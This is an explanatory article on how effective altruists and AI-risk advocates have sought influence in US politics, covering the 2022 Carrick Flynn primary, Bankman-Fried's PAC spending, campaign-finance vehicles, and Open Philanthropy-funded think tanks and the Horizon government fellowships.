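# Why effective altruists and AI-risk advocates have struggled to build lasting influence in US politics

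## Who the advocates are and how influence works in American politics

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Since about 2019, its members and donors have tried to shape American policy, along with the related rationalist community and others who fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They have funded think tanks, placed staff in government, lobbied Congress and state legislatures, and spent heavily on elections. Several of these efforts ended soon after they began. Others survive, and observers disagree about how much influence they have and what has limited it.

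### The three communities

EA took shape in Oxford. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* begins its chronology in 2009 with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its founders, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, set up the Centre in 2011, the year the movement got its name. The typical recipient in those years was a charity handing out malaria nets. But MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* recounted in 2022 that the movement also drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and on early AI research in Berkeley. A growing number of members became longtermists, who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and they gave higher priority to pandemics and AI. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna founded Open Philanthropy,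 now called Coefficient Giving. By 2022 it had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI. Even so, global health and development received more than 60% of the grant money from EA-linked organisations between 2012 and 2023, by the Centre's count.

The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog associated with the economist Robin Hanson. They study how to reason better, including probability, cognitive bias and how to change one's mind. They also worried early about advanced AI, since Yudkowsky had already founded the Berkeley institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many rationalists are also effective altruists, and the two communities share donors and a base in the San Francisco Bay Area. They are still distinct, and the Centre for Effective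 Altruism notes that many people who align with one do not align with the other.

AI-risk advocates are people and groups seeking policy to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. They include computer science professors who have never attended an EA meeting, but not effective altruists who spend their careers on malaria. Olvera (2026) wrote in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many effective altruists, including some in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

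For the 2026 elections, it also matters which supporters of AI regulation count as AI-risk advocates. Trackers of campaign money put every group that wants tighter rules on AI under a single "pro-safety" heading, but Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides these groups into two factions. The "AI Safety" faction thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, wants binding rules on the leading developers, and seeks support from both parties. The "AI Populists", who get money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, think the problem is who controls the technology, and want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Only the AI Safety faction fits the definition of AI-risk advocates, though the populists have often been its allies.

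### The label and the borderline cases

Many people who work on AI policy refuse the EA label, including some who would seem to fit it, partly because of its reputation. Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's best-known donor, was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. In September 2026 the Trump administration targeted the movement by name, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. A commenter on *Politics is an EA blindspot*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, said that many people following EA principles work on politics but keep quiet about it on the forum because the brand is toxic in many circles. Another user, answering the forum question *Has EA given up on politics*, thought keeping quiet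 would make sense even if the brand were good, because a strong ideological identity rarely helps in politics.

Others refuse the label because they disagree with the movement. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. And many AI-risk advocates have no view on malaria nets or animal welfare.

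The movement is hard to count because it has no membership process for organisations and the Centre keeps no register of affiliates. The nearest thing to a census is a 2024 survey of individuals, cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). Of the respondents, 70% leaned left, about 69% were men, and 75% were white. Their average age was 32.

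Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the hardest case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was by many accounts a key early figure in EA and now distances himself from it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who also works there. Scribner points out that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist, although *Time* found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. The critic Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, rejects such denials and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

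More of these groups can be classified by what they want from government than by what their founders believe. By that test, Anthropic's own lobbying is corporate lobbying, because Anthropic is an AI company with a commercial stake in the rules it lobbies for. Public First Action, a nonprofit to which Anthropic gave $40 million, according to Gage, is an AI-risk advocacy group, since it campaigns for binding rules against catastrophic harm. The source of the money still matters, because depending on one company makes a group more vulnerable than having a thousand donors would, and gives critics an obvious line of attack.

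### Where decisions get made

Members of Congress vote on hundreds of measures and have time to master very few, so they rely on their staff. A House aide may cover a dozen subjects, meeting with lobbyists and experts, writing the memos from which the member decides, and working with the chamber's lawyers to draft bills. Someone who can give that aide a reliable explanation at short notice, or a usable paragraph of legislative language, has influence without having won any votes. Aides change jobs often, so advocates have to keep building new relationships.

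Each bill then goes to a committee, and most bills go no further. The chair decides which ones get a hearing and a vote, so an indifferent chair can block a proposal that has a hundred co-sponsors. Advocates therefore look for a champion, an elected official who puts effort and political capital into an issue beyond voting for it. A champion with seniority on the right committee is as valuable as several who lack it.

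In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must agree to end debate on most bills before a final vote. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. A contested law on AI therefore needs support from both parties, unless its sponsors can attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation, or fit it into the budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Presidents can act faster through executive orders, but a successor can revoke an order on the first day in office.

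Elections decide who holds these posts, and the party primary is often the decisive one. Most House districts lean so heavily toward one party that its nominee will win the seat. In midterm years only about a fifth of eligible voters take part in primaries, so a few thousand votes can decide the result. That attracts outside donors, but it also gives weight to things they cannot easily buy, such as long-standing local relationships and the endorsement of a union or a mayor.

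A state may regulate AI on its own until Congress preempts it by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the subject. Most state chambers need only a simple majority to pass a bill, and their members have less staff and time than members of Congress, so outside expertise has more influence. A law in a large state such as California can also change what companies do everywhere. State legislative work attracts few ambitious outsiders. In a 2020 forum thread, *Why are party politics not an EA priority?*, one participant mentioned an active member of the community who had served as a state representative in New Hampshire and had to quit because the job took a great deal of time and was effectively unpaid.

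### The legal vehicles

American law sorts political money by what the recipient does with it. Four vehicles matter most.

| Vehicle | Can the donor deduct the gift? | Lobbying | Elections | Cap on one person's gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | Within limits | None | None |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No | Unlimited | Some, but not as its main activity | None |
| Hard money (a gift to a candidate's campaign) | No | Not its purpose | The candidate decides how to spend it | $3,500 per election in 2025–26 |
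| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, without coordinating with candidates | None |

Think tanks and research institutes are usually 501(c)(3) charities. They may freely publish, brief officials and train future staffers. Lobbying, which roughly means urging legislators to support or oppose particular legislation, must stay a minor part of their work. Under the formula that many charities choose, even the largest may spend no more than $1 million a year on it. Charities may not endorse candidates. To do more, advocates often run a 501(c)(4) alongside the charity, with separate accounts and sometimes the same leadership.

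Federal Election Commission (FEC) limits on hard money given to candidates apply separately to the primary and general elections. One person could therefore give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle from 6 November 2024 to 3 November 2026, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC raises contribution limits for 2025-2026* (2025). A run-off or special election has its own limit, and donated goods and services count at their normal price, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*. The same donor could also give $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC) and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. The FEC adjusts the main individual limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, so new figures are due in 2027.

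Super PACs, by contrast, may accept any sum from individuals, companies and unions, but they cannot give any of it to a candidate, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*. If a hundred supporters each give a campaign the maximum, the candidate controls $700,000. One rich donor can give ten times as much to a super PAC in an afternoon, but the candidate may have no say in the advertisements it buys. These rules steer donors towards some kinds of work and away from others, which is a large part of how money helps explain the advocates' struggle to build lasting influence.

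Advocates also combine these types of organizations. Public First Action, a nonprofit, has two affiliated PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democratic candidates, and Defending Our Values supports Republican ones.

### What counts as durable influence

Winning a meeting, a vote or even an election proves little if the gain disappears with the next change of government. Durable influence is influence that outlasts one donor, one election cycle or one administration. Four measures give a fair test of it:

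- Surviving laws: statutes still in force, and still enforced, after the majority that passed them has gone.
- Surviving organisations: groups that keep working once their first large donor leaves or fails.
- Champions who stay in office: elected officials who win again, or move up, and go on spending effort on the issue.
- Access to both parties: offices on each side that take the meetings and sometimes supply the votes.

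The campaign to let cities build more housing, which calls itself YIMBY ("yes in my back yard"), does well on all four. Olvera counts the movement among EA's achievements because EA-linked money was its first big source of funding. California's 2017 law speeding up housing approvals stayed in force after the governor who signed it left office, and the legislature extended it in 2023. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Pro-housing groups from the 2010s are still active, and Montana passed similar reforms under a Republican governor.

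President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI fails the first measure. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, which AI-risk advocates had wanted. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and did not need Congress to act. Some of the people and organisations behind the order's ideas carried on, so the four measures need separate answers.

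### The early case for staying out

For most of their history, both communities discouraged talk of party politics, for several reasons. The most famous argument came from Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), which held that people evolved to treat political argument as a fight for survival, so that "arguments are soldiers" and conceding a point feels like treason. Yudkowsky advised writers who want to teach clear thinking to avoid examples from current party politics, but added that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical. In January 2020, LessWrong's moderators announced that they might hide posts about the presidential election, and their *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* conceded that the norm had become broader than Yudkowsky's original post. They also worried that political threads would attract people who cared mainly about politics and drive out those who had come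 for something else.

Hanson's *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007) describes policy as a space with thousands of dimensions, of which public debate covers a handful, such as higher or lower taxes. He cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in congressional votes. Two big teams are already pulling along that dimension, he argued, so one more person adds almost nothing and has little reason for confidence about which side is right. He thought it better to pull the rope sideways, towards changes that nobody has thought to resist, though he admitted that such proposals find it harder to gain support or attention. His argument also depends on there being no opponent, so it suits an obscure question of pandemic preparedness much better than a rule that costs large companies money.

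A third argument, made by a forum user in the 2020 thread on party politics, was that a would-be member of Congress may have to win several unlikely contests in a row, against rivals who fight harder the better the campaign goes, and that a single newcomer in Congress often cannot do much. Policy work is more flexible and can continue after a bad election. The EA Forum's own rules also limit campaigning on the site. *Politics on the EA Forum* keeps posts for or against a candidate off the front page, though the moderators reserved the right to make an exception in extreme circumstances.

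Temperament probably mattered as much as any of these arguments. Ozy Brennan writes in *The Effective Altruist Approach to Politics* that effective altruists tend to assume their political opponents are mistaken about facts rather than after different things. They distrust slogans because slogans leave out caveats, and they are comfortable among other educated people in think tanks and the civil service. Brennan, a sympathetic observer, calls this "a bit of an elitist streak".

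Critics inside the movement later argued that the habit had done harm. *Politics is an EA blindspot* gave the American aid cuts of 2025 as the main example. The cuts were probably the largest event in global health this decade, yet they completely surprised most of a community that specialised in global health. Commenters doubted that foresight would have helped, since a few friendlier members of Congress could hardly have stopped the cuts. The author agreed that knowing in advance might not have given anyone much leverage, but thought that contingency plans could have preserved more of the HIV programme PEPFAR.

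Not everyone was so reticent, and people held back more in what they wrote on the forums than in how they spent their money. Moskovitz repeatedly gave large sums to Democrats, and in 2022 donors and volunteers from the movement supported Carrick Flynn, the first effective altruist to run for Congress.

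## The 2022 Oregon campaign and Sam Bankman-Fried's political network

In January 2022 Carrick Flynn entered the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district, a seat the state gained after the 2020 census. It had no incumbent and leaned Democratic, so the winner of the 17 May primary would probably go to Congress. Nine Democrats ran. Flynn made preventing the next pandemic his first priority, and his supporters in EA hoped he would become the champion the issue lacked.

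### The candidate and the case for early donations

Flynn was 35 and had never held office. He grew up poor in rural Oregon, where a flood left him homeless as a child, and later earned degrees from the University of Oregon and Yale Law School, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. He worked on poverty and health in India, Kenya, Liberia and elsewhere, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and did research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He moved back to Oregon in 2020. A month before the primary, Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) reported that he had voted in only two of the past 30 elections, though he had registered in Oregon as a teenager.

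The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a close friend of Flynn's, argued for early donations in a personal post on the EA Forum. The Biden administration had proposed a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, and Congress had funded almost none of it. The grantmaker wrote that nobody was trying desperately to pass the plan, though members did not oppose it. If Flynn's election gave something like the plan even a 1-in-500 chance of eventually passing, that would be worth more than $100 million in expected pandemic spending.

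Flynn's campaign needed many modest gifts because the law capped direct donations to candidates, then at $2,900 per donor per election. Candidates spend much of their time phoning donors, and the grantmaker guessed that $1 million at the start would free more than 250 hours of Flynn's time and raise his chance of winning by more than two percentage points. At that rate, donating made sense for anyone who thought a win was worth more than $50 million in donations. The grantmaker thought it was easily worth that much, since Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before.

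Multiplying the guesses together (a two-point gain in the chance of winning, 1 in 500, and $65 billion) gives $2.6 million of expected pandemic spending for $1 million in donations. The grantmaker meant the figures to be cautious, and Flynn might have done other good in Congress. But counting only the pandemic plan, the expected spending would have been less than the donations if either probability was three times too high.

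Readers' estimates of Flynn's chances ranged from about 5% to 40% or more. One sceptic, who followed elections closely, warned that a newcomer without government experience was unlikely to beat state legislators with local endorsements. Flynn's supporters pointed to his life story, campaign team, fundraising and Twitter following. Another reader complained that the post read like marketing, and expected community leaders to disapprove of anyone who criticised Flynn. Several well-known members replied that they had given the legal maximum. The post moved off the forum's front page after about a day, as the rule on candidates required.

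The appeal worked, and Flynn's campaign had taken in $830,000 by the end of March and $1.15 million in all, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*. But the case for small gifts depended on the campaign being short of money, which soon stopped being true. One early donor, who had just been on the phone with a team that seemed overstretched, wrote after the loss that they had never considered that a rich donor might step in. The donor might not have given if they had known that a PAC would spend millions.

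### Eleven million dollars from one PAC

Protect Our Future registered with the Federal Election Commission on 18 January 2022, three days before Flynn's campaign did. It was a hybrid PAC, which keeps one account for unlimited independent spending, like a super PAC, and another for capped gifts to candidates. Its stated aim was to elect champions for pandemic prevention, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). Bankman-Fried gave it $27 million, about 95% of what it raised, according to a calculation in Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC*. The PAC's first filing listed the donor as Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held the money for him, but a spokesperson later identified Bankman-Fried as the source, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don't always win elections*.

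The PAC bought its first advertisements for Flynn on 22 February. By the primary it had spent $10.5 million promoting him and $936,000 attacking Andrea Salinas, a state representative and his strongest rival, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. It bought all of the attack advertising in the last week of the race. Salinas was the only Democrat it spent money against.

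Most of this money seems to have bought very little. In late March, a pollster working for another candidate, Matt West, surveyed 400 likely Democratic voters. Flynn led with 18%, while Salinas, West and Cody Reynolds had 6% each and 37% were undecided, according to Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency-Backed Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Leads Race, Opposing Campaign Poll Found* (2022). Judging by the dates of its purchases, Protect Our Future had by then spent about $3.7 million on Flynn. It later spent another $6.8 million promoting him. Yet an early May poll for Salinas's campaign put her at 18% and Flynn at 14%, according to MacKenzie's *Will candidate Carrick Flynn's $8M do the trick?*, and Flynn's final share of the vote was 18%. Both polls came from rival campaigns and had sizeable margins of error. Still, the most likely explanation is that the early advertising made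 an unknown candidate the front-runner within weeks, and that the later $6.8 million won him hardly any of the undecided voters.

Bad publicity may also have hurt Flynn's campaign. Besides the story about his voting record, he faced public condemnation from a group of Oregon environmental organisations after saying on a podcast that protections for the spotted owl made him "indignant or angry" because people had lost their livelihoods as a result. MacKenzie, who listened to the podcast, thought critics had misrepresented Flynn as an anti-environmentalist.

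In April, House Majority PAC, a group close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi that normally spends against Republicans, put almost $1 million behind Flynn. Six of his eight rivals jointly denounced the decision, according to *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite* (VanderHart, 2022). A third group, Justice Unites Us, also advertised for Flynn, starting late enough in April that federal rules let it withhold its donor's name until after the vote. Willamette Week (2022) found that the donor was Protect Our Future. Bankman-Fried had also given money to House Majority PAC.

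BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, had recruited Salinas early and helped her find staff and consultants. After House Majority PAC intervened for Flynn, BOLD PAC launched its largest-ever independent campaign for a single candidate, which it put at $1.4 million, according to The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022). BOLD PAC's chair, Representative Ruben Gallego, said House Majority PAC had "overplayed their hand in thinking that we wouldn't respond". Flynn's most prestigious endorsement therefore also led to the spending that let Salinas, his main opponent, compete on television.

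### The result and the cost per vote

Salinas won 26,101 votes and Flynn 13,052, according to Oregon's official count, the *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022). Flynn came second and lost all five counties, including Yamhill, where he lived. He conceded that night and offered to help Salinas win in November.

Willamette Week (2022) reported that national super PACs spent more than $13 million on Flynn's behalf. The Hill reported about $1.6 million in outside support for Salinas, and Protos reported about half a million dollars for her own campaign.

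| | Flynn | Salinas |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 13,052 (18%) | 26,101 (37%) |
| Outside spending | More than $13 million | About $1.6 million |
| Candidate's own campaign | $1.15 million | About $0.5 million |
| Cost per vote | About $1,100 | About $80 |

The difference in cost per vote may be even larger, because entries in ProPublica's *Chc Bold Pac Independent Expenditures* suggest that BOLD PAC reported one $450,000 advertising purchase twice. Without the duplicate, Salinas's cost per vote falls to about $65. Money also did little for Reynolds, a cryptocurrency investor, who spent $2.7 million according to ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race* and received 7,951 votes, at about $340 each.

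Salinas had far more donors who could vote for her. Protos found that Oregonians gave $349,000 to her campaign and $20,200 to Flynn's.

### What effective altruists concluded

Post-mortems began appearing on the EA Forum as the votes came in. In *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, Daniel Eth found the loss encouraging because Flynn had finished second of nine despite having few local connections, little practice at speaking like a politician and only recently moved to the state, all problems that a better-prepared candidate could avoid. Eth advised future candidates to settle in a community, hold local office first and vote in every election. He guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they dedicated themselves to it. One second-place finish, after record spending, is weak evidence for such a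 high estimate. A local Democratic chair who replied to Eth thought Flynn would have done worse in a smaller field.

Eth doubted that the amount of spending was the main problem. Bankman-Fried had put between $1 million and $2 million behind several candidates elsewhere. Their opponents also called them tools of the cryptocurrency industry, but the charge mostly failed. He argued that voters would not feel very differently about $10 million than about $2 million. Unlike the Oregon candidate, the others had political records, which gave voters a reason to trust their motives.

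An essay published two days after the vote took a different view of the money, concluding that a modest sum early in a campaign provides most of the benefit. It drew on research by the political scientist Adam Bonica, who found in 2017 that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins a contested primary. Early money keeps a candidate from dropping out in the first months and attracts support from professional political organisations. The essay roughly estimated from Bonica's data that Flynn's share of the money, about 90%, should have given him an 85% chance of winning, but he lost two to one. It suggested that donors give many candidates with strong local ties enough to get started, without giving any of them so much that it looks crass.

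Bonica himself warned that the money may not cause candidates to win, because donors may favour those who were going to win anyway. One commenter added that findings from ordinary races may not apply to an unusual candidate with ten times the normal funding.

Eth thought that a candidate with a better record could have succeeded with that much funding, while the essay argued that spending so much was itself a mistake. The Oregon race cannot show which view is right, because Flynn had both little experience and extraordinary funding. Protect Our Future's other races help only a little, since none of its experienced candidates received anything close to $10 million. The polls favour the essay on one point, since Flynn's support stopped growing long before the spending did, but they are weaker evidence about whether a different candidate's support would have stalled at the same level.

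Others still thought the bet was good. One commenter estimated that $13 million had bought a 30% chance of winning the primary and, after that, an 80% chance of winning in November. That is about $54 million per expected seat, a price the commenter would pay again. Another forum user replied that 30% was too high for a newcomer facing a state representative with the party's backing. The price rises to $325 million if the chance of winning the primary was 5%, as the early sceptic had suggested.

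In July a user writing as iamasockpuppet rejected the whole project in *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*. The essay argued that Flynn could not have delivered the pandemic plan as a new member of Congress. Republicans were likely to win the House that autumn, and the Senate's 60-vote rule would probably have blocked the plan anyway. Of the 101 new representatives in the last full Congress, only 14 had been the lead sponsor of a bill that passed. Even high-profile movements of newcomers, such as the Tea Party Republicans and the left-wing Democrats known as the Squad, had failed to achieve their main goals.

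The broader argument against running more candidates was that electing its own people would turn EA into a faction of the Democratic Party. Members of Congress vote on many questions on which EA has no position. Only about 3% of effective altruists were on the right, and most lived in places where only a Democrat could win. Republican offices would stop listening, and every opposing candidate would have a reason to attack EA by name. The author followed Hanson's advice to "pull the rope sideways", which means pushing for changes that the two parties aren't already fighting over, and recommended influencing politicians already in office.

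Some readers replied that a movement seeking power is different from an individual effective altruist running as a conventional politician, who could be a loyal party member and still work on pandemics or AI when those subjects came up. One argued that a freshman's weakness matters less than it seems, because incumbents usually win reelection and gain influence with seniority. Another pointed out that people who wanted effective altruists in office were often keenest on Republican candidates, for the reasons the essay gave. The author answered that Flynn's campaign, the only real example, was the movement's project and that the national press had presented it that way.

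Eth and iamasockpuppet also disagreed about whether the EA label hurts a candidate. Flynn was openly an effective altruist and a vegan, and had co-written work on superintelligent AI with Nick Bostrom. Opponents attacked none of this, which Eth took as evidence that a tie to EA makes little difference to voters. The essay's explanation was that cryptocurrency was easier to attack. This is more convincing, because a campaign with an easy attack doesn't need to explain an obscure philosophy to voters. It also fits the events of 2026, when the Trump administration thought EA was well enough known to attack by name.

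### Guarding Against Pandemics and the other races

Bankman-Fried's network was already lobbying sitting politicians through Guarding Against Pandemics, which he partly financed and which his brother Gabe, a former congressional aide, had founded in 2020. The group pressed Congress for the $30 billion that the Biden administration requested in 2021 for pandemic preparedness, most of which Congress never approved. It courted both parties, and by July 2022 it had endorsed five sitting Republicans, including Nancy Mace of South Carolina and Mike Simpson of Idaho, a member of the committee that writes spending bills.

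Protect Our Future grew out of the same circle. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had been a strategist at the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics, and its spokesman told FactCheck.org that it considered the lobbying group's endorsements when deciding where to spend. It spent only in Democratic House primaries. The lobbying group's own PAC gave Flynn $1,000, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Carrick Flynn For Oregon in the 2022 cycle*.

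Protect Our Future spent almost half of its $24 million in independent expenditures on Flynn. It spent the rest on 17 other Democrats, an average of about $750,000 each.

| Result in 2022 | Candidates Protect Our Future supported |
|---|---|
| Lost the primary | Carrick Flynn, Adam Hollier, Joshua Lafazan |
| Won the primary, lost in November | Francis Conole, Laura Gillen |
| Won the seat | Shontel Brown, Nikki Budzinski, Jasmine Crockett, Valerie Foushee, Maxwell Frost, Jesús García, Robert Garcia, Jonathan Jackson, Sydney Kamlager, Lucy McBath, Morgan McGarvey, Robert Menendez, Jared Moskowitz |

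Fifteen of the PAC's 18 candidates got through their primaries, a good record by the usual standard of political committees. Much of that record reflects the choice of candidates, since Brown, McBath and Jesús García were already in Congress and several others were strong contenders before the PAC backed them. Money may have mattered more for newcomers such as Frost, a 25-year-old activist on whom the PAC spent nearly $1 million. These victories don't show that the winners became champions of pandemic prevention, the PAC's stated purpose. Unlike Flynn, they had built their careers on other subjects, and they had other supporters to satisfy.

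### The collapse of FTX

Shortly after Flynn's defeat, Bankman-Fried told a podcast that he might spend $1 billion on the 2024 elections. But FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterms. Protect Our Future had already spent nearly everything it had raised, and finished the year with $334,468, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*. The bankruptcy cut off money from both of its major donors, Bankman-Fried and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

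The company's new managers then tried to recover political donations for its customers and other creditors. They told recipients to return the money or face legal action to recover it with interest, as Willamette Week's *Bankrupt Crypto Firm FTX Wants Political Contributions Back* (2023) reported. Giving the same amount to charity would not protect recipients, so a politician who had already donated Bankman-Fried's money might have to pay it a second time. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its patron and its influence in Washington, and the scandal did lasting damage to EA's reputation.

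Thirteen members of Congress whom the network had supported took their seats in January 2023, but neither organisation could keep working with them. In Oregon, Flynn had at least repaired relations with Salinas, whom his supporters had spent $936,000 attacking. Greenough wrote on the EA Forum that Flynn gave her general-election campaign the maximum of $2,900. Greenough had also asked Salinas about pandemic prevention, and reported that she would welcome advice on legislation from Flynn or other experts. Salinas won the seat in November 2022.

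## Think tanks, government fellowships and lobbying groups in Washington

Bankman-Fried's political network lasted less than three years. Open Philanthropy, whose money came from Moskovitz and Tuna rather than FTX, had begun its policy work earlier and continued it after FTX collapsed. From 2019 it sought influence through experts, staffers and private meetings rather than through voters. It funded a new think tank, fellows who worked inside government offices, and research at one of the country's oldest think tanks. Groups that openly lobbied Congress for strict AI laws came later and had far less money.

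### CSET and the chip export controls

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to Georgetown University for a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Flynn did research before running for Congress. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists another $8 million in January 2021 (*Center for Security and Emerging Technology*) and $38.9 million that August. The three grants total about $102 million. By May 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

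As well as publishing research, CSET supplied government officials. Matheny held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he recruited Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policy. He did this under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university monthly. These details come from government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

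Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which the administration first announced in October 2022. Many effective altruists support such controls because they worry about China's military uses of AI and its lack of limits on research. National security officials also had reason to want them, since the chips could strengthen China's armed forces. The government might have restricted chip sales even if CSET had never existed, and CSET's clearest contribution was supplying an official who could design the policy.

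Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Critics saw a conflict of interest. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

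In 2025, the Trump administration rescinded Biden's last chip rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world. The decision did not repeal the earlier, separate restrictions on China.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, who helped recruit staff for CSET, kept meeting people who understood AI well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and it was often easier to hire policy experts and teach them the basics of AI. He started a fellowship to train the technical people in policy. Open Philanthropy incubated it and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot then turned it into an independent charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

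The fellowship has four steps:

1. People with a background in AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology apply in the summer. The deadline for the 2027 fellowship was 30 August 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).
2. From January to March, the successful applicants train part-time and mostly online while keeping their jobs. They study how the federal government works, practise writing policy memos and learn the main debates on AI and biosecurity. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet policy experts, as Opportunity Desk described for the 2026 class.
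3. In April and May, Horizon introduces the fellows to possible hosts, which may be executive agencies, congressional offices and committees, or think tanks. The fellow and the host must both agree to the match.
4. The fellow works full-time for the host for one or two years, and Horizon covers the cost. Some spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government.

In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000, plus money for health insurance. Pay for 2027 ranges from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to Rutgers. Zwetsloot said he didn't want the 2023 pay to be so high that the programme attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Congressional offices get fellows for free, and a fellow can spend most of the week on one of the dozen subjects an aide covers.

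The host decides what the fellow works on. Early fellows studied how to audit AI tools for equity, looked into biotechnology research in Russia, and helped run the federal programme that sent out free COVID tests. Other placements were closer to the concerns of Horizon's main donor. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Both received offers to stay in government.

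Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays disputing the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Horizon's rules limit what donors can demand, but the programme still draws more attention to AI and biotechnology in every office it reaches, because it recruits mostly experts in those two subjects.

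The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more for 2026, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early that year. *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows, all working in Congress, in the 2026 class of TechCongress, another technology fellowship. Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count. Horizon fellows have also worked at the White House, the Defense Department, the RAND Corporation and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

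Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations to the institute, found that everyone who had finished the Horizon fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. A later notice, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, put the share who moved into full-time government jobs at more than 90%. Horizon has also outlasted a change of administration and has access to both parties, which are two signs of durable influence. Its finances are less secure. It has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but Good Ventures alone gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

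### Politico's investigation of the network

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry with senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young into how to regulate AI. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

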